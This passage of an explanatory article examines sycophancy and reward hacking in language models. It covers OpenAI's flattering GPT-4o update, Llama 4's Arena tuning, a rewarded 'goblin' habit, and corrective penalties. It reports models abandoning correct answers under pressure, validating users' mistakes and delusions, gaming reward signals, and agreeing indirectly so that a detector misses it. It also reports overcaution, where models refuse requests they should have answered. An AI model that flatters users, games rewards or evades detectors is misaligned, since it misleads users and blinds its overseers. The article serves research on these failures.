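Neither signal changes from row to row. The tilt turns positive when the thumbs signal has 37.5 per cent of the weight, and near that point a small change in the mixture has a large effect. Several changes that each look harmless when tested separately could therefore push the mixture past that point when combined.

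The raters here were ordinary users, who judged one answer at a time without a correction to compare it with. OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, which makes it more informative than a thumbs-up. However, users can only object to mistakes they notice.

A few days earlier, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* had explained more briefly that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and that the model had drifted towards answers that were "overly supportive but disingenuous". The same statement lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback among the signals OpenAI normally used to teach its models. The April update may therefore have changed how this feedback entered the reward, and perhaps its weight, rather than introducing it.

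### Choosing which version to release

Before its release, the update generally did well in OpenAI's automated evaluations, including those of the model's behaviour. In an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small share of users and compares their reactions with everyone else's, people seemed to like it. None of the evaluations required for release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, discouraged it. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

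In the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) describe how OpenAI chose among candidate versions of ChatGPT. They interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Engineers had built many slightly different candidates, kept a handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety, and tested these on users. The clear favourite was a version that employees called HH. Four employees said that users preferred its answers and were more likely to return to it daily.

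The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH too readily prolonged conversations and validated people in over-the-top language. According to three employees, the team set up a chat channel to discuss the problem. OpenAI gave more weight to the performance figures and released HH to everyone on 25 April.

Choosing a release by A/B test is also optimisation. It applies best-of-N to whole models, with users' approval and return visits as the proxy reward. The earlier filter on intelligence and safety may have increased the influence of personality. Because only candidates with high scores on both pass the filter, the finalists probably differ less in ability than the original candidates did, so the A/B result depends more on other differences, such as personality.

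This effect can be strong. Suppose users' approval of five finalists is the sum of two independent qualities, ability and agreeableness, with standard deviations of 0.2 and 1 respectively. On average, the favourite's approval will be 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, and 96 per cent of that lead will come from agreeableness. Neither account gives the real finalists' scores, so the actual share could be much smaller.

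Picking one of five applies only mild optimisation pressure compared with reinforcement learning. The more serious weakness is that the A/B test relied on the same kind of judgement as the new reward. If users give flattery a thumbs-up during training, they will probably also prefer the flattering version in a test, so the test is unlikely to reveal the training error.

Return visits have a similar weakness, because people come back to assistants that make them feel clever as well as to useful ones, and a visit doesn't show which reason applied. OpenAI's spokesperson told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company pays attention to return visits because they show that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. Cheng and colleagues' experiments, however, found that people trusted sycophantic models more.

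### The rollback and what followed

The reaction was much worse outside the test group, where OpenAI's most vocal users immediately complained about unearned flattery. One mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". By Sunday OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the hidden instructions that precede every conversation, and on Monday it began a full rollback that took about 24 hours.

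The rollback restored a version from late March that employees called GG. Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had described "the last couple of" updates as too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. OpenAI kept it because going back further would have lost the March update's gains in mathematics, science and coding. A released model combines many qualities, so a company can't withdraw the flattery and keep everything else.

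OpenAI also promised to add tests for sycophancy to those required before a release, and to treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a release even when A/B tests look good. It would give more weight to hands-on testing and consider trying new versions on volunteers first. In its first statement, OpenAI had also promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily when using feedback. This should reduce the reward for flattery that people soon tire of, but long-term satisfaction is still a form of approval, and someone who never discovers that an answer was wrong may stay satisfied with it for years.

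The commercial incentive also persisted. In August 2025 OpenAI switched its default model to GPT-5, which validated users less and pushed back against delusional thinking. Some users found it cold. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October the head of ChatGPT told employees the safer version wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5 per cent by the end of the year.

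Public evidence doesn't fully establish what caused the April episode. According to the Times, OpenAI's teams blamed it on giving too much weight to conversations that users had liked. In its own statement, OpenAI more cautiously attributed it to several changes. Neither account describes a version trained without the thumbs signal, which would show how much that signal mattered, or reports how sycophantic the model was before and after the update. HH may also have won its A/B test partly because it was better at other things.

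The damage the update did is even harder to estimate. The Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. These cases are a reason to take sycophancy seriously, but the count doesn't show how many of the crises ChatGPT caused. HH was also the default for only a few days, while the newspaper describes months of conversations with excessively agreeable versions.

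### Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena

In the same month, a different company produced a model that voters on Chatbot Arena liked unusually well. Voters there choose between pairs of anonymous answers. The platform fits the Bradley–Terry model to their votes, estimating a strength for each assistant instead of a reward for each answer, and converts the strengths into scores like chess ratings. An assistant with a 100-point lead over another beats it about 64 per cent of the time.

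Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025. In the announcement, reproduced in Willison's *llama 4*, Meta advertised a score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version" of one model, Maverick, which put it second in the ranking. This version, which Meta's website described as optimised for "conversationality" (Tech Edition, 2025), was not the one developers could download.

LMArena, the organisation behind the platform, responded by publishing more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), it said Meta should have made clearer that the model was customised "to optimize for human preference". The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that, in these contests, Maverick's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted than its rivals', with frequent emoticons. A few days later the standard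 version entered the ranking in 32nd place.

### Separating style from strength

The Arena's organisers already had a way to estimate how much votes depend on style. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), from the research group that then ran the platform, adds terms for style to the formula for a win:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\big(m_A - m_B + g_1 z_1 + g_2 z_2 + \dots\big).$$

Here $m_A$ and $m_B$ are the strengths of the two assistants. Each $z$ is the difference between the two answers in one feature of style, and each $g$ is the weight that voters give to it. For length the difference is

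$$z = \frac{\text{length}_A - \text{length}_B}{\text{length}_A + \text{length}_B},$$

which LMSYS then rescales so that the weights of different features are comparable. Dividing by the total makes the difference relative. Twenty extra tokens give a value of 0.33 when the answers have 40 and 20 tokens, but only 0.02 when they have 520 and 500.

Fitting the assistants' strengths and the style weights together gives each assistant a strength score with the estimated effect of style removed. In April 2025, Chen, Chiang and colleagues extended the method to emoji and tone in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, using a language model to sort answers into five tones from very negative to very positive. The table gives some of the weights from the two analyses.

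| Feature of the answer | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 0.238 |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.020 |
| Headings | 0.024 | 0.029 |
| Bold text | 0.019 | 0.014 |
| Number of emoji | | −0.004 |
| Very positive tone | | 0.029 |
| Neutral tone | | −0.026 |
| Negative tone | | −0.043 |

Length had by far the largest effect. A one-unit advantage in length on the rescaled measure raises an even chance of winning to 56 per cent, while the same advantage in lists raises it to less than 51. When LMSYS left length out of the calculation, the weight on lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111, presumably because longer answers contain more lists, so the weight on lists included some of the effect of length.

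Tone looks more important in the raw results. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64 per cent of the time and negative ones 78 per cent. Some of this advantage may come from the answers' length or formatting, or from the strength of the models that wrote them, all of which the fitted weights account for. However, very negative answers beat negative ones 65 per cent of the time, which Chen and colleagues attribute to users who had asked the assistant to insult them.

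Controlling for style changed the rankings considerably. In the 2024 analysis, GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. The experimental Maverick fell from 2nd to 5th in April 2025. It also did worse when Chen and colleagues controlled for style, tone and emoji together. It probably gained few votes from emoji, since their weight was just below zero.

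The experimental version still ranked fifth, far above the standard version at 32nd, so the measured style features can't account for the whole difference between them. The experimental version may have appealed to voters in ways that nobody measured, or it may have been better in conversation. The Decoder adds that score differences between models are often marginal, so a small gap can lower a model's rank by many places.

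Style control can also remove credit for real quality. A step-by-step explanation makes an answer longer and often more accurate, and LMSYS warns that its method can't separate the two effects because it relies on observational votes. Measuring the effect of length alone would require an experiment that varied length while keeping the content the same.

Length was therefore the easiest feature to exploit in this case, with formatting and tone well behind. Agreement also wins some votes on the Arena, as the earlier figures showed. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that the more agreeable answer had an advantage of 16.3 percentage points when the stakes of the user's claim were high and 7.8 when they were low. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, where the instructions called for honesty, the advantage fell from 12.5 points to 2.9 as the stakes rose. Nobody has published a comparison of how agreeable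 the experimental and standard versions of Maverick were.

### Picking the best of 27

The taste of the Arena's voters can influence a model when a developer trains on data that reflect it, or tests several versions privately and publishes the one voters like best. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) identified 27 private versions that Meta tested on the Arena in March 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4, and 16 more on the separate ranking for images, 43 in total. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which also enters models in the Arena.

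Singh and colleagues call this a best-of-N strategy. Each version's measured score depends partly on luck because the number of votes is limited, so the highest of several scores is on average too high. They estimated the gain by simulation, but the paper's figures are inconsistent. The gain is about 100 points for 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points for 20 in another.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that these numbers depend on the researchers' arbitrary choice of how much the simulated versions differ. It estimates the bias at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and says this shrinks to zero as new votes arrive. It also denies that only favoured companies could test privately, stating that any developer may do so if there is capacity.

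Singh and colleagues also tested the strategy in practice. They entered the same Cohere model twice under different names, and it scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. Each score had a margin of error of around 20 points, so chance could easily explain the 17-point gap. Two different versions scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. That gap is about 2.2 standard errors, which is harder to attribute to chance.

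The dispute over luck leaves out the gain from selecting for real appeal to voters, which matters more for reward hacking. Suppose 27 versions differ in real appeal with a standard deviation of 20 points, and luck adds an error with a standard deviation of 5. The version with the highest measured score would beat the average by about 41 points, 39 from real appeal and 2 from luck. Scoring that version again with new votes would remove only the 2 points from luck.

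LMArena treats that lasting gain as a benefit. It argues that any substantial rise in score must come from a substantial improvement in the model, and that it is "a positive thing", as quoted by The Decoder, if private testing helps developers optimise for millions of people's preferences. This is right if voters prefer a version because it is more useful, but new votes will confirm a preference for longer, more cheerful answers just as reliably.

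Training on Arena data can also raise a model's score without improving much else. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a model on mixtures with no Arena data and with 70 per cent Arena data. Its win rate on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the platform, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent, but its performance on other tasks improved little. LMArena replies that ArenaHard uses an AI judge, so the result doesn't show how human voters would react.

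Meta has not published how it customised the experimental Maverick or which of the 27 versions it entered, so the link between private testing and second place remains an inference. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later said that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. His account does not contradict that of Meta's head of generative AI, who had denied a separate accusation at the time, that the company had trained on test questions, and had blamed uneven quality elsewhere on unfinished software.

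### Goblins in ChatGPT

The feature an optimiser exploits can be something other than agreement or length, such as a type of metaphor. In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that ChatGPT was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI looked into its verbal habits. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that "goblin" had become 175 per cent more frequent since the launch and "gremlin" 52 per cent. The model was using these creatures in metaphors, and they became even more common after GPT-5.4.

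Most of ChatGPT's mentions of goblins came from "Nerdy", one of the personalities users could choose, which came with instructions to be playful and to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy produced 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of its mentions of goblins, about 78 times as many mentions per response as everywhere else.

The instruction explains some of the playfulness, but OpenAI also used a reward signal in training that was meant to encourage the Nerdy personality. Its researchers compared the rewards for answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with those for other answers to the same task. The answers with those words scored higher in 76.2 per cent of the datasets they examined. The post doesn't give the size of the advantage or specify whether people or an AI model supplied the judgements behind the reward.

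A mention of a goblin, like agreement, fits into an answer about almost anything, so it is easy for an optimiser to exploit. Under the earlier exponential formula, optimisation multiplies the frequency of such a rare habit by roughly $e^{\beta w}$, where $w$ is the reward for the habit. An increase of 175 per cent means multiplying by 2.75, which requires $\beta w$ of only about 1. If three successive models each multiplied the frequency by 2.75, the habit would become 21 times as common.

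Another reason the habit spread from one model to the next is that developers often reuse a model's answers as examples for later training. Some rewarded answers that mentioned goblins became examples, and the next model learned the habit from them before its own reinforcement learning began. When OpenAI searched the example answers for GPT-5.5, it found many that mentioned goblins and gremlins. It also found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons used in the same way, although most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

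The habit also spread beyond the Nerdy personality, where it had been rewarded. During training, mentions of creatures rose by nearly the same proportion in answers without the Nerdy instruction as in answers with it. GPT-5.5 mentioned creatures more often than GPT-5.4, even though OpenAI never released GPT-5.5 with the Nerdy personality. This is direct evidence that a reward given in one situation can change behaviour in others, an effect the earlier derivations leave out.

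OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured mentions of creatures and filtered those mentions out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so the company instructed Codex, its coding tool, not to mention goblins.

This case has the best evidence of the three, because OpenAI could examine the reward itself and follow the habit through training. The evidence still doesn't prove that the word itself earned the reward. Answers that mention goblins are probably more playful in other ways too, and the reward was supposed to encourage playfulness. OpenAI could separate the two effects by replacing the goblins with plainer words and scoring the same answers again, but it doesn't report such a test.

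The references to goblins were also easier to discover than sycophancy. Anyone can search for the word, and it looks out of place in an answer about tax law, whereas recognising undeserved agreement requires knowing the facts.

### How sycophantic assistants are now

In its 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5, which describes the model's pre-release tests, Anthropic rates sycophancy as "markedly improved" over Claude Sonnet 4.6. It also reports a slight increase in "wet blanket" responses, which are excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralising. Reporting both is useful because penalising agreement risks making a model needlessly discouraging. But an improvement over one earlier model doesn't show how often the new one still agrees when it shouldn't.

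Independent tests are less encouraging. *I Told ChatGPT I Was a Scientist* (Illingworth, 2026) describes a report that UNESCO and University College London published in November 2026. Researchers disputed correct answers that 15 models had given to climate questions. All 15 models abandoned a significant share of these answers, mostly at the first objection. The report doesn't break down these results by model, so it can't show whether the most capable ones abandoned fewer.

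Illingworth then tried something similar on ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, using three false claims about climate change and three kinds of pressure: plain disagreement, a claim to be an expert, and an argument from made-up evidence. Only ChatGPT gave way, and it stopped correcting him after he said he was a scientist. He ran just one conversation for each combination of assistant, claim and pressure, 27 in all, so the test shows that this can still happen but not how often.

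Models can differ widely in how often they agree inappropriately. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models, including Claude 4.6 Opus, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 3,298 messages. A language model wrote each message in the voice of an invented person, using tactics such as flattery, hostility or an appeal to authority to invite undeserved agreement. The rate of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18 per cent for the best model to 47.88 per cent for the worst, with some of the Claude models near the low end. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models, so these figures don't describe their latest assistants.

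The 14 models agreed inappropriately most often with users who seemed least open to disagreement. The average rate was 34.2 per cent when the user's message showed little openness to disagreement and 14.0 per cent when it showed a lot. In the preference data, raters also favoured agreeable answers more strongly when the user sounded defensive. This suggests that the models may have learned the habit from raters' preferences, but they could also have learned it from ordinary human writing.

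### What a user profile adds

Many assistants now place a summary of the user, or parts of earlier conversations, before a new question. OpenAI wrote in its account of the April 2025 update that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, but that there was no evidence of a broad effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested this directly by giving the same 14 models the same messages with and without such context.

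Placing a one-paragraph profile of the invented person directly before that person's message raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points on average. The rate rose for every model, by between 0.3 points (Claude 4.6 Opus) and 21.4 points (GPT-4o Mini). A profile of somebody else made little difference, so the increase came from the profile matching the user.

Earlier conversation had a smaller effect. The researchers inserted about 32,000 tokens, roughly the length of a short novella. Questions and answers about mathematics, science and coding lowered inappropriate agreement by 1.45 points. Conversations that revealed something about a person raised it by 1.70 to 2.55 points, even when that person had not written the message. Personal conversation may make a model respond more sociably and so object less often.

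The profile had less effect when a long conversation separated it from the message. It added 3.87 points after the technical conversation and 1.82 after a conversation with the same invented person. Distance probably weakened its effect in both cases, and in the second the conversation already contained much of the same information.

This experiment involves no training, so the profile changes only which of its existing behaviours a model shows. A model that has learned to give people answers they like can do so more accurately when it has information about them, although imitation of human writing could produce the same result. Training on approval may therefore have effects that a test without personal context would miss.

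The size of the effect in everyday use is uncertain. Every profile in the test was explicit and accurate, and every message invited agreement, whereas a real assistant's memory is often patchy and most questions don't invite flattery. Bhattacharjee and colleagues therefore describe the experiment as a stress test. In it, a matching profile raised inappropriate agreement on average about as much for high-stakes claims (6.99 points) as for medium-stakes ones (6.94 points).

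## Remedies, and how pressure shifts to other features

Developers can try to reduce undeserved agreement by changing the judgements, the learned reward or the optimisation. Improving the judgements comes closest to removing the cause, but it takes time and money. Correcting the reward takes less of both, though it can make answers worse in ways nobody is measuring.

### Who judges, and when

In the earlier example with partly informed raters, a rater who is 90 per cent sure of the 24-hour rule picks the agreeing answer 80 per cent of the time. A rater who knows the rule doesn't exist almost never picks that answer, because the correction is then worth 13 points more. If a share $s$ of raters believe in the rule, the agreeing answer wins about $0.8s$ of its comparisons, so it wins a majority only if $s$ is more than about 62 per cent.

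When the man judges the answers to his own message, every vote comes from someone who holds the misconception, whereas among strangers only a share $s$ of raters hold it. This reasoning underlies the earlier conjecture by Shapira and colleagues about people who judge answers to their own prompts. The conjecture is still untested. A direct test would be to show the same pairs of answers to each prompt's author and to strangers, then train a reward model on each set of votes.

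Using strangers as raters would address only one of the two causes that Shapira and colleagues suggest. Raters may favour answers that match their own beliefs, but they may also favour answers that seem supportive or spare the user embarrassment, even when they know the user is wrong. Strangers can also misjudge what the user needed, and a company that relied on them would give up the thumbs-up votes that its users supply for free.

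Another approach is to ask raters for their judgement later. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) proposes showing raters what happened after the user followed the advice. Waiting for real consequences would be slow, so a language model simulates them. In one test, an assistant advised shoppers on what to buy. Ordinary RLHF made the shoppers more satisfied with the advice but led them to worse purchases. Training on hindsight judgements largely avoided this.

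A rater who learned that the police would have started searching at once would stop believing in the rule, which lowers $s$. But if the simulation contained the same error, it might show an officer sending the man home, which would make the rater more confident in the rule.

### Help with checking facts

In the main worked example, raters noticed the error only 20 per cent of the time, which gave the agreeing answer a lead of 0.138. The table shows how that lead would change if they noticed it more often, and how often a policy that started from an even split would agree with the man after training at β = 10.

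| Raters who notice the error | Lead of the agreeing answer | Agreement after training |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | +0.138 | 80% |
| 30% | −0.038 | 41% |
| 40% | −0.215 | 10% |
| 50% | −0.395 | 2% |

Raters don't need to catch every error for training to favour the correction, because training amplifies even a small lead.

The closest evidence comes from the repeat of the passage-reading experiment, where accuracy rose only when the models had the text containing the answers. Letting raters look things up isn't enough if they are as hurried as Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers. An AI assistant could do the checking for them, but it might share the misconception or be swayed by the same confident tone.

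### Rebalancing the comparisons

A reward model can learn to tell agreement from correctness only from comparisons in which the two differ. A developer could collect more conversations in which the user's claim is false, or give those conversations more weight in training. A language model could sort the claims, as in Bhattacharjee and colleagues' study, though with some errors.

Rebalancing makes the reward model learn the raters' choices on these prompts more accurately, but it doesn't change those choices. If raters prefer the wrong answer 53 per cent of the time, a larger share of such comparisons will train the reward model to score that answer higher.

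Rebalancing data by length or style can make a reward model less accurate. *Reward Bias Substitution*, by Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, reviews several attempts. In one, balancing a dataset by length lowered a reward model's accuracy from 61.5 to 52.6 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. In another, Wang, Donoway and Murfet reweighted comparisons to make a reward model less dependent on style. Accuracy on one set of easy safety questions fell by 44 points, because the reweighting had reduced the influence of comparisons in which a long, helpful answer beat a short refusal.

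Adding comparisons can work better than reweighting them. RRM (2025) shuffles prompts and answers to create extra comparisons, which train the reward model to ignore features unrelated to the question. Training a model on the resulting rewards raised its length-adjusted win rate from 33.5 to 52.5 per cent and shortened its answers, but the reward model's accuracy on reasoning questions fell from 94.6 to 90.6 per cent. Shuffling is less suited to removing a bias towards agreement, because agreement depends on the prompt and the answer together.

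### The smallest penalty that stops agreement from rising

A developer who can't change the judgements can subtract a penalty from the reward of agreeing answers. Shapira and colleagues work out how large the penalty should be. They require that, when the user is wrong, the trained policy agrees no more often than the base policy did. Many policies satisfy this, so they choose the one with the smallest KL divergence from the policy that ordinary training would have produced. This keeps as much as possible of what the model learned from the reward.

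The divergence has two parts. One comes from the shares of agreeing and correcting answers, and the other from the relative probabilities of answers within each group. The second part is zero if those relative probabilities stay the same, so the best policy only makes one group more common and the other rarer. Reducing every agreeing answer's probability by the same factor is equivalent to subtracting a constant λ from its reward:

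$$\pi(y) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{base}}(y)\,e^{\beta\,(r(y) - \lambda A(y))},$$

where $A(y)$ is 1 for an agreeing answer and 0 for a correcting one.

As before, let $m_1$ and $m_0$ be the average of $e^{\beta r}$ among agreeing and correcting answers. The penalty multiplies $m_1$ by $e^{-\beta\lambda}$. Agreement stays at its original rate when the two averages are equal, so $e^{-\beta\lambda} m_1 = m_0$. Solving for λ gives their Theorem 6:

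$$\lambda = \max\left\{0,\ \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}.$$

The maximum is there because no penalty is necessary if training would not have increased agreement anyway.

For the man with the missing brother, every agreeing answer has a reward 0.138 higher than every correcting one. Then $m_1/m_0 = e^{0.138\beta}$, and the penalty is 0.138 at any β, which cancels the tilt. At β = 10 the policy agrees with him 50 per cent of the time instead of 80. That meets the requirement, but half of the answers are still wrong. Reducing agreement to 5 per cent at the same β would take a penalty of 0.43.

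The right penalty depends on β when rewards vary within the groups. Suppose all corrections score 1, one agreeing answer in a hundred calls the man a hero and scores 5, and the other agreeing answers score 0. The formula gives no penalty at β = 0.5 and a penalty of 1.70 at β = 2. At β = 2 the penalty keeps agreement at 50 per cent, but more than 99 per cent of the agreeing answers call him a hero, because the requirement limits only how often the policy agrees, not which agreeing answers it gives.

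Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would take too much computation, and the results might not carry over to new prompts, so Shapira and colleagues also derive a single penalty that keeps agreement from rising on average. Agreement can still rise on some prompts if it falls on others. Suppose the tilt is +0.3 on half the prompts and −0.1 on the rest, and the base policy agrees half the time on both. At β = 10, a penalty of 0.1 holds average agreement at 50 per cent, but the policy agrees 88 per cent of the time on the first half and 12 per cent on the second.

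Any such penalty should apply only when the user is wrong, since otherwise it would discourage deserved agreement. Developers therefore have to know which claims are false, as they do for the conditional rewards described earlier. Shapira and colleagues have not tested their penalty in training. They think reducing sycophancy is fairly easy with a reliable detector of agreement, but harder to do without losing other benefits of preference training.

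### What an imperfect detector misses

Papadatos and Freedman (2024) tested a cruder penalty in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*. According to Lamparth and colleagues, the pair trained a linear probe, a weighted sum of a reward model's internal activations, to score how sycophantic an answer is. They subtracted a fixed multiple of this score from the reward, then used best-of-N sampling, with N up to 32, to pick feedback on 300 poems. GPT-4 judged the results.

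With one reward model, UltraRM, sycophancy rose with N under the ordinary reward but fell under the corrected one. With another, Starling-RM, the ordinary reward already reduced sycophancy and the penalty reduced it further. Papadatos and Freedman did not measure whether the chosen feedback was otherwise good, so the penalty's effect on other aspects of quality is unknown.

Choosing from 32 answers is also fairly mild pressure, and a detector that works under it can fail under stronger pressure. Shapira and colleagues note that people often express a view through what they emphasise or leave out, which makes neutrality hard to tell from soft endorsement. A policy can then avoid the penalty by agreeing in ways the detector doesn't recognise.

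Suppose the base policy corrects the man in 50 per cent of its replies, agrees openly in 45 per cent, and agrees indirectly in 5 per cent, for example by suggesting how to pass the time until he can file a report. Both kinds of agreement have the usual lead of 0.138. The detector recognises only open agreement, which gets a penalty of 0.5.

| β | Corrects | Agrees openly | Agrees indirectly |
|---|---|---|---|
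| 0 | 50% | 45% | 5% |
| 10 | 70% | 2% | 28% |
| 20 | 39% | 0% | 61% |

At β = 10 the penalty clearly helps, because without it the policy would agree 80 per cent of the time. At β = 20 the policy agrees more often than it did before training, but the detector finds almost no agreement. A developer who used the same detector to measure success would think the penalty was working better and better.

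### A length penalty that lowered accuracy

Penalising a feature can cause trouble even when a developer can measure it perfectly. Length is the clearest case, since a program can count words without error. Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B against a public reward model with GRPO and subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens. They trained four models at each setting, with different random seeds.

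The models answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU and trivia questions from TriviaQA. For the trivia questions, they had to produce the answer themselves and state how confident they were. The tests also measured how often a model gave up a right answer when the user objected.

| Measure | Before training | No penalty | Penalty of 4 | Penalty of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer length, in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
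| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Right answers given up | 65% | 58% | 65% | 60% |

The larger penalty shortened answers as intended and left MMLU accuracy unchanged, but TriviaQA accuracy fell by 15 points and stated confidence rose by 4. Confidence also became a worse guide to correctness, as the chance that a right answer was given higher confidence than a wrong one fell from 72 to 65 per cent. Training without a penalty caused none of these problems.

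Lamparth and colleagues call it bias substitution when a correction aimed at one feature moves the optimisation pressure to another. They argue that a length penalty removes hedges because hedging takes words and reward models tend to prefer confident answers. They did not test directly whether the trained models' rewards depended more on confidence. The gap between stated confidence and accuracy grew by 19 points, but 15 of those came from lower accuracy. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that the penalty did harm than that the pressure moved to confidence.

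The size of the accuracy loss is also uncertain. With a penalty of 8, the 95 per cent confidence interval for TriviaQA accuracy is 29 to 52 per cent, entirely below the result without a penalty. The experiment used only one starting model, one reward model and one set of training prompts.

Lamparth and colleagues report that Miao and colleagues (2025) tried the same kind of length penalty on three larger models and found a different side effect. Quality still declined late in training, and the models had become overcautious, refusing requests they should have answered. The finding of overcaution is based on examples, since Miao and colleagues did not measure refusals with and without the penalty.

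### Where the pressure goes

The earlier covariance formula shows when a penalty on one feature changes another. Subtracting $\lambda$ times the length from the reward changes any other feature $f$, under light pressure, by approximately

$$-\beta\,\lambda\,\mathrm{Cov}(f, \text{length}).$$

A length penalty makes features associated with short answers more common and those associated with long answers rarer. If hedged answers are longer, the penalty makes the policy sound more certain. If detailed answers are longer and more accurate, it makes the policy less accurate. Features unrelated to length stay as common as before, provided β stays the same.

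Removing one feature's influence on reward may increase the pressure on the others. GRPO divides each reward by the standard deviation of its group. If length causes three quarters of the variance in reward, removing its influence halves the standard deviation and so doubles every other feature's effect on training. This can help, as in the example of the student's proof, where agreement supplied nearly all of the training signal and removing it would leave only correctness. But with a real reward model, the remaining features will include some that nobody wants to strengthen.

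The effect of a length penalty on sycophancy depends on whether sycophantic answers are longer or shorter than honest ones, and the evidence conflicts. Lamparth and colleagues cite *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* by Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), the source of the detector mentioned earlier. In that paper, a policy trained to exploit only the preference for length, or only the preference for sycophancy, also exploited the other more. This suggests that penalising length could reduce sycophancy too.

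Lamparth and colleagues found the opposite relationship in ordinary answers. They analysed 14,375 replies from eight models to Reddit users who had described a personal conflict and been judged in the wrong by other users. Replies that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after adjusting for the model and the post. This makes sense because correcting someone takes more explanation than agreeing with them. Penalising length would then favour endorsement. But the researchers found no reliable link between length and each model's separate verdict on who was at fault.

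The training experiment is inconclusive on this point. The share of right answers that models gave up did not change significantly as the penalty increased, but it was already high before training, which may have left little room for an increase.

### Why a fixed test set can't reveal the shift

Developers usually test a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers, for example by checking how often it ranks the better of two answers higher. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score of this kind can distinguish a successful correction from a harmful one, even if the testers know the true quality of every answer in the set.

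A simplified version of their proof starts with a reward that is the sum of length, confidence and true quality, each with a standard deviation of 1. The developer then removes length from the reward. The three features are unrelated in the test set, but length may be related to the other two in answers from the policy the developer will train. The table applies the formula above at β = 1 to four possible policies, all with confidence and quality unrelated.

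| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |

All four rows use the same reward model, correction and test set, so their test scores are identical, but quality rises in two rows and falls in the other two. Adding more test questions or measuring more features doesn't help, because the rows differ in answers that the test set doesn't represent.

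A correction can also change the trained policy a great deal without changing the reward model's test accuracy. If it halves every reward, for example, the reward model ranks all pairs as before, but training behaves as if β had been halved.

Testers can partly avoid these problems by drawing the test answers from the base policy. If they know β, they can weight each answer by $e^{\beta r}$ to estimate what training will do. The estimate becomes unreliable under strong pressure, because training then favours answers that the base policy almost never gives, so the sample contains few of them.

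Lamparth and colleagues found a similar gap when they re-tested a published length correction, which subtracts from each answer's reward the average reward for answers of that length. Across five reward models, it reduced the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But an optimiser compares only answers to the same prompt, and within prompts the average rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116. When the researchers used the corrected rewards to pick the best of 64 answers, quality fell for two reward models, rose for two and barely changed for the fifth.

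### What better tests would measure

Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published attempts to correct reward models or preference training, and found that none reported enough to show it had removed a bias without moving it elsewhere. In five, true quality fell in at least one setting, though two of these results come from the researchers' own re-tests. Twelve reported better answers after optimisation but did not check enough other features. The remaining thirteen did not isolate how the correction affected the quality of a policy's answers.

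The 30 methods didn't necessarily fail. The standard is strict, since any change in another unwanted feature, even an improvement, counts against a clean success. But none of the studies measured how confident the optimised models sounded, although confidence is one of the features a length correction is most likely to affect.

The researchers recommend optimising a policy against the reward both with and without the correction, then comparing the answers. Best-of-N or a short training run is enough. They advise developers to

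- measure true quality with a judge that doesn't share the reward's criteria;
- track at least length, confidence and sycophancy, whichever feature the correction targets;
- repeat the comparison with at least two starting models from different families;
- report the spread of rewards before and after the correction.

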